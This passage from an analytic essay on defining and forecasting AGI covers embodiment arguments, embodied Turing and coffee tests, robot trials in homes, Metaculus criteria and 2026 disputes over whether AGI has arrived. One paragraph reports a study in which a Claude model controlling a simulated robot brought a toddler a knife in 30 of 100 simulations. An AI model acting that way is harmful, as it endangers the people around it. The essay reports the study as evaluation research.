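Brooks also met opposition at the time. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, agreed that a startling amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, but thought there was a limit to what a creature without concepts could do. *Intelligence without Robots* questioned whether researchers needed robots and proposed operating systems and databases as real environments for "softbots", or software robots. A softbot in the UNIX operating system had to plan with incomplete information and revise its plans as it acted, but it did not have to see or walk.

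### The argument from known examples

Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) offer a more direct argument in *NeuroAI and Beyond*. They hypothesise that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient, based on three reasons together. First, the only agreed examples of intelligent agents have bodies. Second, many animals count as intelligent if intelligence is adaptive behaviour that lets an organism learn, survive and reproduce. Third, the complex behaviour of octopuses or chimpanzees is evolutionarily continuous with that of people.

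The inference from "all known intelligent agents have bodies" to "intelligence requires a body" is weak. All agreed examples of intelligent agents are also made of cells and descended from the same early life on Earth, but few people would conclude that intelligence requires either. The sample also couldn't have included an intelligence without a body, because natural selection works only on organisms. The probability that every intelligence produced by evolution has a body is therefore 1 whether or not a body is necessary, so by Bayes' theorem the observation should not change anyone's confidence in either hypothesis.

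Limiting the list to "agreed" cases also excludes language models, the obvious candidates for intelligence without a body, because people disagree about them. The broad definition of intelligence doesn't help either, since it includes survival and reproduction and so already implies an organism.

Bakshi proposes a better way to reason from human intelligence, the only known case. A property is necessary only if a system without it could not become competent in some substantial class of domains. A system with no body, real or borrowed, could never become a competent carpenter, so by this criterion a body is necessary if carpentry is one of the domains. But that is the scope claim, and it gives no reason to think that a system without a body would be worse at law or physics.

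Fellous and colleagues suggest that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence and that embodiment may be the key to "actual" general intelligence. The distinction is sometimes real, since simulated rain does not make anything wet. But a simulated calculator that gives the right answer has actually calculated it. Distinguishing simulated from actual intelligence does not settle whether intelligence is more like rain or more like calculation, which is the question at issue.

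### Ma and Narayanan's counter-argument

Ma and Narayanan argue that intelligence does not require a body. They examine five established definitions of intelligence, including Legg and Hutter's and Chollet's, and conclude that any agent with four particular properties would satisfy all five. They then argue that a digital agent could have each of these properties.

- **Motivation** requires an agent to rank some states as better than others. Survival gives organisms a reason to do this, but Ma and Narayanan regard survival as just one difficult, long-lasting goal, and a digital agent could have others.
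- **Prediction** does not even require grounding, because language models predict text very well from statistical patterns alone.
- **Understanding of causality** comes from acting and observing what changes. The environment must follow consistent rules, but it need not be physical.
- **Learning from experience** requires feedback about which outcomes are good and a way to improve. Programs that mastered chess and Go by playing against themselves had both.

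They illustrate the argument with their imagined agent on a server, which now has to earn a set amount of money in a fixed time. It could sell code fixes or simple software, compare the returns and expand whatever pays best. A cooperative human transfers money and gets the agent past websites' bot checks, but only on its instructions. This help weakens the example, because the agent relies on a person's body whenever it needs one. The argument is about thinking, though, and the agent would still do that itself.

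A larger problem is that the four properties are not enough for *general* intelligence, since a rat arguably has all of them. They also don't guarantee intelligence in Chollet's sense, which depends on how efficiently a system learns, because an agent that learns from experience could need thousands of years of it. The argument therefore makes it plausible that a digital agent could be intelligent to some degree, but does not establish how intelligent it could become.

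The conclusion also depends on defining embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world. Ma and Narayanan acknowledge that other definitions could lead to different conclusions. In the table, their four properties stay the same and only the definition of embodiment varies.

| Meaning of embodiment | Would an agent with the four properties need it? |
|---|---|
| Structural coupling: agent and environment can each change the other | Yes, because it learns about causes by acting and observing the results |
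| A model of how its own outputs affect its inputs, used in perception or control | Probably, because it must tell its own effects from other changes |
| A physical or simulated body with sensors and actuators | No, if files and web pages are a rich enough environment |
| Physical presence | No |
| A living body | No, if survival is only one goal among many |

The conclusion reverses if embodiment is defined as structural coupling. Ma and Narayanan define an agent as something that senses and acts in a continuous loop, with outputs that influence its later inputs. Any such agent is embodied in Quick and colleagues' sense. But this gives defenders of embodiment very little support, because the granite outcrop in Antarctica and the agent on the server are also embodied in that sense.

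The third row matters most for the dispute with Fellous and colleagues, who count simulated systems as embodied. An AI that developed in a virtual world with a virtual body would be consistent with their hypothesis, but it would also count as intelligence without embodiment in Ma and Narayanan's sense. The two sides really disagree about whether an agent with only files, tools and web pages could become generally intelligent.

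The two sides are closer on the developmental claim than their papers' titles suggest. Ma and Narayanan expect AI to arise first from embodiment, because a sufficiently rich and consistent digital world is hard to build. They also accept that bodily experience may be the only practical way to acquire an intuition for physics, but they deny that intelligence requires one.

### Whether thought requires the senses

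In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2024) considers an even more extreme case, a "pure thinker" that has never been able to sense anything. He counts awareness of one's own body as sensing, and says his arguments apply equally to the claim that thought requires the capacity for movement. In a precursor to this idea, the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna imagined a floating man who comes into existence in mid-air, sees and touches nothing, and still knows that he exists.

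Chalmers begins by imagining a being that thinks only about arithmetic and proves that there are infinitely many primes. We seem able to conceive of this being without contradiction. He takes this as a reason to believe such a being is possible, unless something about the nature of thought rules it out.

He then examines theories that might rule out a pure thinker, each of which has a weak and a strong version. For example, it is plausible that some concepts, such as "red", consist partly of sensory experience. A pure thinker would be impossible only if all concepts did, including "two" and "plus", and he finds the evidence for that poor. He gives similar answers to the theories that all thought depends on the environment, external tools, the body or action.

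A pure thinker would still have serious limits. It could think about logic, causes and its own existence, and could speculate that something outside it causes its thoughts. It could not fully grasp "red", "painful" or "dancing", or know how to ride a bicycle. It also could not think about Barack Obama as a particular person, because nothing would connect it to him. If it could also exchange text, it would escape this last limit, because other people's use of the name "Obama" traces back to him.

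This is a good reply to the constitutive claim, at least about thought. It is weaker against the developmental claim, because we can conceive of a being without knowing how anyone could produce it. Chalmers himself thinks it very likely that a human born without any senses would never develop the ability to think.

General intelligence also differs from a capacity for thought. Definitions based on achieving goals or acquiring skills require some channel to an environment, though a text channel may be enough. On Legg and Hutter's measure, a system that thinks but never acts would score no better than an agent that does nothing, however many theorems it proved internally.

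### Three tests that involve a body

Harnad (1991) proposed the total Turing test in *Other Bodies, Other Minds*. To pass, a robot must be able to do everything real people can do in the world of objects and other people, in a way that people cannot tell apart from how real people do it. The robot does not have to look human. Harnad reasoned that we credit other people with minds because of how they behave, and that their behaviour includes much more than typing.

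Stevan Harnad proposed the total Turing test, which requires a robot to act in the world as people do as well as converse, partly to answer John Searle's Chinese room argument. Searle imagined answering questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding the language, and concluded that a program doing the same would not understand it either. The argument works because Searle can do everything the program does. A robot that passes the total Turing test also has cameras, and Searle cannot replace them by following rules. If he looks at the objects himself, he really does see them. *Minds, Machines and Turing* argues that robotic performance is the appropriate standard for cognitive science, because conversation alone is open to Searle's objection and requiring a match with people's internal workings as well would be needlessly strict.

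Harnad doubted that a machine could pass even the typed test without the abilities needed to pass the robotic one. He pointed out that many species can move around but lack language, while he knew of none that has language but can't move around. GPT-4.5's success in Jones and Bergen's five-minute conversations is evidence against his view but doesn't refute it, because he had in mind a test that could last a lifetime.

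More recent experiments suggest that a model can write fluently and still act incompetently. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, both as written hypotheticals and with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in text. With the robot they often failed to understand their surroundings, and Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The scenarios were meant to provoke failures, so the rates do not apply to ordinary use, but the results make success in conversation poor evidence of success with a body.

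The coffee test is much narrower. It began when Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, said that no robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. According to Assembly Magazine, he has also challenged inventors to build one that can do so in his house. Foresight's *AGI Roadmap meeting* turned the remark into a test. The robot starts outside a typical home whose occupant has no connection with the robot's makers. It must knock, explain itself, find the kitchen and the supplies, make coffee to the occupant's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically.

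Foresight presents the coffee task as a basic hurdle for "embodied AGI", and estimates that a ten-year-old with a week's practice in different homes could manage it in the vast majority of houses. It argues that the test rewards general learning, because anyone who wanted only coffee would build a coffee maker into the robot. But a company might also want to pass a famous test, and could train a robot extensively on coffee and little else. Its success might reveal as little about general ability as strong chess play did.

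In the embodied Turing test proposed by Zador and colleagues, an artificial animal passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of the real animal. The test might require an artificial beaver to build a dam or an artificial squirrel to jump through trees. Researchers would start with worms and flies and progress to fish, rodents and primates, comparing each model with recordings of real animals.

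| Test | What the machine must do | Standard of comparison | Can a simulated body pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total Turing test | Everything people can do | Ordinary people | No |
| Coffee test | Make and serve coffee in a stranger's home | Roughly, a practised ten-year-old | No |
| Embodied Turing test | Behave like a member of a chosen species | Animals of that species | Yes |

As in Turing's original game, a machine can fail either of the two tests of indistinguishability by being too good, and the result depends on who judges and for how long. A judge could easily tell a robot that never tired from a person, or an artificial squirrel that never missed a branch from a real one. With enough recordings, a statistician could probably find some difference between any artificial squirrel and a real one.

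Passing the embodied Turing test is also evidence of general intelligence only if the theory behind the test is right. An artificial beaver that behaved exactly like a real one would pass, but it could not do accounting. Zador and colleagues think the step from such a system to human-level intelligence would be comparatively small, but nobody has built one yet, so the size of the step is still a guess.

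### Robots in unfamiliar homes

By 2025, models that control robots from text and camera images could carry out long tasks and adapt to unfamiliar settings, according to Bhamidipaty and colleagues. In September 2026, the robot maker Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in one of the broadest trials in real homes. Adcock (2026), who runs the company, said it rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and used the robot there without new training. The technology outlet 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026) reports that the robot succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts (56%) at chores such as making beds, folding towels and picking things up.

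The robot was tested on familiar kinds of chores, but in new homes and with new objects. A version with the same hardware and task data but without the broad pretraining succeeded in only 9% of trials. No single test task made up more than 1.9% of the pretraining data, so most of the improvement probably came from general experience rather than practice on the test tasks.

A robot can be far more reliable at one chore. In July 2026 Sunday Robotics said its wheeled robot Memo folded laundry in unfamiliar homes with a success rate of over 99%, even with garments it had not trained on, according to IT之家's *美国初创公司发布机器人AI模型ACT-2，宣称在陌生家庭叠衣成功率超99%* (2026). The company's head, Tony Zhao, complained that viewers of robot videos rarely know how many attempts came before the successful one. He wants companies to state the task, the setting, and how much extra training or human help the robot needs in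 a new place, details that the claim that a robot "can do housework" leaves out.

Making coffee remains difficult even in simulation. *ZimaBlue* (2026) reports results on RoboCasa365, a benchmark of simulated kitchen tasks. The paper's model averaged 78.1% on simple tasks such as opening a drawer, but prepared coffee in only 22% of 50 attempts.

| System | Setting | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
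| Helix 2.5 | 30 unfamiliar real homes | Various chores | 56% |
| Memo | Unfamiliar real homes | Folding laundry | Over 99% |
| ZimaBlue | Simulated kitchens | Simple tasks | 78.1% |
| ZimaBlue | Simulated kitchens | Preparing coffee | 22% |

None of these results shows a robot passing the coffee test, which combines household work with conversation and a search through someone else's cupboards. The chance of failure grows with each step. If a robot had an independent 90% chance of succeeding at each of six steps, it would complete all six about 53% of the time (0.9⁶). To serve coffee in 90% of homes, it would need to succeed at each step about 98% of the time.

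Paying customers still get human help along with the robot. *149元保洁，机器人先被普通家庭上了一课* (梁, 2026) describes a Chinese service that charges 149 yuan for three hours of cleaning and sends a human cleaner and an engineer with the robot. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* reported in August 2026 that startups were beginning to test humanoids for home use and that experts expected wider adoption to take years.

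Some systems now control a robot body without having learned through one, which also bears on the developmental claim. *OpenRUA* (2026) describes agents that write and correct their own control programs while they work, instead of relying on motor skills learned from robot demonstrations. They completed 28.1% of the multi-step RoboCasa365 tasks that are excluded from the benchmark's training data, and 26.3% of those that are included. Bhamidipaty and colleagues report that Astra, a general-purpose model, has outperformed leading specialised robot models at manipulating objects. A success rate of about a quarter is far from human skill, but it is higher than one would expect if physical competence could come only from practice with a body.

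### Physical tasks in definitions of AGI

The definitions compared earlier differ in how they treat physical work. *Levels of AGI* requires only cognitive tasks, and none of the ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI* involves controlling a body. Under either definition, a system could qualify as AGI even if every robot it controlled failed at physical tasks. Gubrud's 1997 definition implicitly covers physical work, and Mumuni and Mumuni include sensorimotor control. If a robot fails at 44% of simple household chores, that is strong evidence that the system controlling it is not AGI under these definitions. Chojecki's scale falls between the two groups because it drops embodiment only for software agents.

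The usual reason for leaving out physical tasks is that the hardware may cause a failure, as it would if Goertzel's robot student lacked working hands. This calls for testing the controller more carefully rather than ignoring physical skill. A tester could have a person operate the same robot remotely, with the same cameras and time limit. If the person made the coffee and the AI did not, the robot's body would not explain the difference. Sunday's training method provides some evidence of this kind. Volunteers do chores while wearing a glove that closely matches the structure of Memo's hand, so the shape of the hand does not prevent those chores.

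Physical tasks matter most when general intelligence is defined by the work a system can do. A system that could do every desk job but could not lay bricks or lift a patient would leave a large part of the economy to people, unless it could direct robots or human workers to do the rest. If the definition is instead meant to warn of AI that can design weapons or break into computer systems, there is less reason to require physical skills before a system qualifies.

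## How the choice of definition moves forecasts

Forecasters will usually predict a later arrival date for AGI if their definition requires physical work, so a forecast means little without its definition. Careful forecasters therefore publish resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether the predicted event has happened.

The *State of AI Report 2026*, which the investor Nathan Benaich published in October, gives no rules for grading its boldest prediction, "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that without a definition nobody will know how to grade it. This is unusual for the report, whose predictions Benaich grades every year. When a prediction has several conditions, he checks all of them. Last year's ten predictions included two hits, five partial hits and three misses.

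A forecast tied to a specific measurement can fail quickly and clearly. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the best AI's 50% time horizon on software tasks at the end of the year. METR then estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. By early March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra judged her forecast much too low and raised it to over 100 hours. Her prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal was harder to grade. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) she says she first thought it had clearly failed, then found the case more ambiguous.

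### Metaculus's two questions

Two long-running questions on Metaculus, a forecasting website, each define general AI by a list of tests. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) sets four conditions that a typical college-educated person could easily meet. The stricter question, about "general AI", sets four harder conditions that at least some people can meet. The table summarises the criteria as reproduced in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

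| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Consistently pass the kind of Turing test that the Loebner Prize set for its silver medal | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to unmask the machine |
| Language and knowledge | Score 90% on a robust Winograd test, which uses common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to | Average 90% on a set of expert questions from many fields, with at least 75% in every field |
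| Mathematics or programming | Match the 75th percentile of students on the SAT mathematics section, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, counting only one answer to each |
| Learning or physical skill | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent, from instructions that a person could read |

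For both questions, one unified system has to meet all the conditions. For example, it should be able to explain its answer to an exam question or report its progress while it builds the car. Four separate programs that share a menu would not qualify.

The robot clause requires the system to work autonomously once it has suitable actuators, and a single demonstration is enough. The clause makes the stricter question partly a forecast about robotics, because an AI that could do every desk job would not satisfy it unless it could also control a robot well enough to fit small parts together. The clause also does not specify some details, such as how much the robot's makers may adapt the hardware to the task and what counts as a "satisfactory" car.

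A definition that lists several conditions tends to produce later forecasts, because the question resolves only when a system meets all of them. If each of four conditions had an independent 80% chance of being met by 2030, the chance of meeting all four by then would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%. In practice the same advances help with several conditions, so the chance of meeting all four would be higher than 41%, but no higher than the 80% chance of meeting each one alone.

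A system can satisfy either question through a public demonstration or through a confident and credible statement by its developers that it meets the criteria. If people dispute whether a system qualifies as weakly general, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote. A similar committee can resolve the stricter question. OpenAI's statement in September 2026 that Astra likely marks the onset of AGI does not qualify by itself, because the developers must say that the system meets these particular conditions, including the robot assembly.

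In October 2025, the forecasters' combined estimate was October 2027 for weakly general AI and June 2033 for general AI. By mid-2026, Metaculus listed 3 September 2027 for the weaker question, with the middle half of the forecast running from September 2026 to November 2029. The estimate for the stricter question was 8 November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. The stricter question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, was still open in early December 2026, and its estimate had moved to 15 April 2030.

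The forecasts are not very consistent with one another. Metaculus also asks how long after weakly general AI the first superintelligent AI will appear, and the estimate in mid-2026 was 28.1 months. Adding that to September 2027, the date for weakly general AI, gives January 2030, ten months before the date for general AI at the time. Yet a superintelligent AI should be able to build a model car, as the general AI question requires. Medians do not strictly add up, and far fewer people answered the question about superintelligence, but the mismatch suggests that some forecasters gave a date without thinking about the robot clause or any other clause.

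### Has any system met the weaker criteria?

The estimate for general AI moved more than three years closer between October 2025 and December 2026, but the estimate for weakly general AI had moved only about six weeks by mid-2026. This may be because the question about weakly general AI now depends more on whether anyone runs the right tests than on what AI can do.

People disagree about which conditions remain. According to Blockchain News, the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick said in February 2026 that only the Atari game was left. *On the Loebner Silver Prize a Turing test* (2023) describes the Turing test as the hardest condition, because it is the only one with opponents who try to make the machine fail.

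GPT-4.5's success in five-minute conversations supports Mollick but is not conclusive. The clause requires a system to pass the kind of test used for the Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on Turing's game. The contest stopped using judges in 2019 and then ended, so no future contest can show whether a model would have won. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), resolved as "ambiguous".

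A trader on Manifold, a prediction market, raised another problem with forecasts that rely on a Turing test. Companies train their leading models not to pass themselves off as human, so a model might be able to pass the test years before anyone releases a version that does. A judge could also identify the machine by asking for something its company's rules forbid, but its refusal would reveal little about its intelligence.

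If a model is trained on much of the internet, its training data probably includes more than ten SAT exams, in which case even a perfect score would not strictly meet the mathematics condition. Few outsiders could check how many exams the data includes, and forecasters have to guess whether three reasonable judges would overlook the excess.

### Two descriptions of nearly the same event

The clearest evidence that wording matters comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), for which Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. They randomly assigned each respondent to one of two questions. One was about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the other was about "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines can do every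 occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions asked about feasibility, not adoption.

The median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence, which covers every task, and 2116 for full automation, which covers every occupation, as Aguilera Briones also notes. Both the 69-year gap and the order are strange. If an occupation consists of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so full automation should be possible no later than high-level machine intelligence and at least as probable by any given year. Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent had to contradict themselves. But respondents were assigned to the questions at random, which makes it very unlikely that one group just happened to be so much more cautious.

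Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap. They suggest it may be a framing effect, in which people answer differently when the same thing is described differently. They also say that the relationship between tasks and occupations is debatable. A nurse's job, for example, might involve more than the items in a job description, such as noticing what needs doing and taking responsibility for it. If respondents thought of "tasks" as short, separate exercises, they could expect machines to master them all long before machines could replace a nurse, without contradicting themselves.

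The surrounding questions also differed. Respondents asked about occupations had first estimated when machines could do several particular jobs, which may have reminded them of obstacles. Only those asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That assumption should make their forecasts earlier, but respondents would need an enormous fear of disruption for it to explain a 69-year difference.

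Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, while ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, the researchers' date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047. A year of unusually visible progress changed the forecast by 13 years, less than a fifth of the 69-year difference between the two wordings. This is good evidence that researchers had no stable date in mind, and quoting only 2047 or only 2116 gives a misleading impression of what they expected.

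### 2050 or 2027?

Two groups with carefully written definitions reached very different dates in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Lee gives the threshold as 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median of 2050 for the experts, assuming it happens this century, and 2047 for the superforecasters.

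The assumption makes the dates look earlier than they are. The experts gave about an 80% chance of reaching the milestone before 2100. If half of that probability falls before 2050, the chance by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, so AGI doesn't become more likely than not until after 2050.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, focuses on a narrower milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher". AI reaches it when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers without any AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all predicted that AI would probably reach this milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development substantially.

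| Forecaster | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus | One system passes all four strict tests, including robot assembly | April 2030 |
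| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if this century |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if this century |

The difference between automating AI research and automating all desk work seems to explain little of the gap between 2027 and 2050. Lifland and colleagues also forecast a broad milestone, "top-expert-dominating AI", which can automate all white-collar work, and they give it a 35% to 65% chance before 2028. This milestone is at least as demanding as the panel's AGI in most respects, since it compares AI with top experts rather than 90th-percentile professionals. The groups therefore disagree by about two decades even when their definitions are similar. In Lifland and colleagues' view, replacing the narrow milestone with the broad one seems to add months,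 or perhaps a few years.

Others expect that step to take much longer. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that evidence of faster AI research is not evidence that the resulting systems will soon master everything else. For example, AI might still have to collect data in other fields, and better algorithms would not necessarily speed that up. If a panellist expected superhuman AI researchers in 2032 but broad expertise only in 2050, the definition would account for 18 of the 23 years between 2027 and 2050. That share therefore depends on how people expect AI to develop, which they disagree about. Asking the panel to date the narrower milestone as well would show how much of the gap comes from the definition.

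The timing of the forecasts also matters. The panel answered in April and May, while Lifland and colleagues wrote after METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past. That estimate influenced them more than any other piece of evidence. Their forecasts had already been changing even though their definitions had not. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median for the automation of software engineering from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months.

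Forecasters also have different track records. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This suggests that the panel's dates may be too late. It is weaker evidence for 2027, because people who correctly predict next year's benchmark scores can still misjudge how far AI with those scores is from replacing every professional.

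Forecasters also have to predict the panel's judgment, because its members will decide by majority whether AI has met the definition. An earlier survey of the panel caused confusion by asking what percentage of panellists would eventually choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of progress by 2030. Expecting 40% of panellists to choose "rapid" is different from expecting a 40% chance of rapid progress. *Forecasting Research Institute's Introducing LEAP* was criticised for treating the two as the same, and the institute corrected it. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute* (2025) also objects that even the "slow" scenario described something close to AGI, which left sceptics without a suitable answer.

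### Tests that demand too much or too little

A definition can lead to a later forecast because it requires more than human-level intelligence. Under one proposal, a system would count as AGI once it could replace people in more than half of all jobs. The usual objection, raised in an online debate, is that no human could do half of all jobs, so the test would detect a superintelligence but miss a machine with the abilities of one person. The same debate used the name "Barnettian AGI" for a system that meets Metaculus's stricter criteria, which Matthew Barnett wrote.

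Whether the objection succeeds depends on how one counts jobs. Suppose an economy has ten occupations, and 60% of workers are in three that are easy to learn, such as cashier, clerk and assembly worker. Someone who could learn those three could do more than half of all jobs if each worker's position counts as a job, but only 30% if each occupation does. Counting positions makes the test much more reasonable for a single person, at least one who speaks the right languages and has time to train.

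The objection applies more strongly to several of the definitions above. Nobody outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every desk occupation or does every task better and more cheaply than other workers. Even if a forecast of 2047 or 2050 for such a milestone is right, a machine as versatile as an ordinary adult could arrive much earlier. The demanding definitions are still useful to a government planning for mass automation, because employers care whether AI can do their particular jobs, not whether one human could do them all.

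Barnett later replaced his list of conditions with a single "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test. Judges and human participants must all be experts on how AI fails, and the conversation must last at least two hours. The AI passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human participants. The new test does not require superhuman breadth or a robot. In October 2025, the estimate for Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was May 2029, four years earlier than the estimate at the time for the stricter list of conditions.

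A test can also be so easy, or so far from what people mean by intelligence, that a pass fails to convince people. This has happened with shorter Turing tests. One commenter on *Large language models pass the Turing test* conceded that AI had passed the test as Turing described it, but recommended Metaculus's stricter version as more useful. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) distinguishes between people who accept the pass as a sign of intelligence, people who accept the pass but deny that the model is intelligent, and people who deny that any model has passed.

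The same could happen to the stricter question. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* asks whether the system that resolves it will be general enough for the market's creator to call it AGI. Traders gave a 76% chance that it will not, though they had bet so little that the figure means almost nothing. The worry is still reasonable, because a company could train one system on exam questions, programming problems and model kits without making it good at much else. A forecaster who expects this should give an earlier date for the Metaculus question than for AGI, but someone who reads only the headline will probably give the same date for both.

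## Disputes over AGI without an agreed test

Most of the people who argued in 2026 about whether AGI had arrived had not said what would prove them wrong, unlike forecasters who write resolution criteria. OpenAI and Microsoft had a strong reason to agree on criteria, because they had made legal rights depend on AGI, but they changed the rule for recognising it and then removed it from their terms.

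### The *Nature* comment and its critics

In February 2026 the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued in *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* that language models are already generally intelligent. They use a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they think there is no "bright line" test because any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but clear cases are easy to recognise. People have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator doesn't, even though it calculates better than anyone. We attribute intelligence to other people based on what they say and do, without examining their brains, and Chen and colleagues want to judge machines the same way.

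The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that intelligence cannot consist in behaviour alone. In principle, a huge look-up table could contain a good reply to every message anyone might type, yet nobody would call the table intelligent. Nobody could build such a table, because an alphabet of 30 characters allows about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ possible messages of 1,000 characters, and the visible universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin accepts this but says the example still proves the conceptual point.

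Maudlin's other argument matters more for real machines. Shoppers can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but they should look harder if they know that somebody has been making convincing fakes. Similarly, he thinks that knowing engineers built a language model to produce humanlike text should affect what we infer from its answers. The history of chess supports this, since skill at the game indicated wider ability in people but not in machines. This is a reason to test machines more thoroughly, but it does not show that a machine that passed every test would lack intelligence. Maudlin also says that language models prove an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being larger than the universe, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

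Chen and colleagues say that requiring a body reflects an "anthropocentric bias", since we would call an alien intelligent even if it contacted us only by radio. Daniel Story replied that their definition is also anthropocentric, because it refers to the tasks humans can do, and humans can control their bodies. The alien might be intelligent without meeting the definition. Chen and colleagues could answer that moving a body is not a cognitive task, but their verdict would then depend on what counts as cognitive, which the definition does not specify.

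Their answer to the objection about learning also depends on the definition of intelligence. They argue that a chess master who took ten years to reach a level plays as well as one who reached it in a year, so models that need enormous amounts of data may be no less intelligent than children. This is true of skill at chess, but under Chollet's definition the faster learner is more intelligent, so the reply will persuade only people who already reject that definition.

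On another philosophy blog, Leiter Reports, the first commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) said that models had reached that level more than two years earlier, and the second said "No, of course not". One commenter compared intelligence to Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of games, which have no single defining feature. If aliens' favourite pastime was staring at a rock, people could argue endlessly about whether that was a game, because nobody had ever had to apply the word to such a case. Another asked whether the "it" in "is it intelligent?" is one conversation, one model or everything a company runs. *Turing cycles* (2026) concludes that the answer to the question in the comment's title may be yes in one sense and no in another.

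### Brockman and Huang on Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, did not offer a threshold either. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he recalled that OpenAI had once expected everyone to recognise the moment AGI arrived. He now thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". That claim is partly about people's views, and a survey could test that part if respondents knew their own thresholds. Information Age reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

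Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" on 6 September. Nvidia benefits from the excitement, because OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors and 400,000 more were on the way, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026). The post was his second such announcement of the year. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that he had cited the popularity of AI agents the first time. Since AGI can arrive only once, he had either changed his standard or never had a fixed one. Within hours Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and accused him of trying to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat", as Forrester quotes him.

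The AGI Society, an association of AGI researchers, tried to supply what Brockman and Huang had left out. On 10 September it compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers had proposed over the decades, from Turing's game to the coffee test and Nilsson's employment test. It found no generally accepted test and large gaps in the evidence. It had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's game and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something its designers cannot explain from the way they built it.

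Astra's scores on newer benchmarks ranged from 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, to 41.4% on AutomationBench. Whether Astra counts as "general" depends on how one combines these scores, and the Society did not propose a rule for combining them.

The comparison also shows why it matters which system a claim is about. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra had found the proof, and Astra had formalised and verified it. The solution is strong evidence of what OpenAI can build but weaker evidence of the abilities of Astra, the model that Brockman and Huang were discussing.

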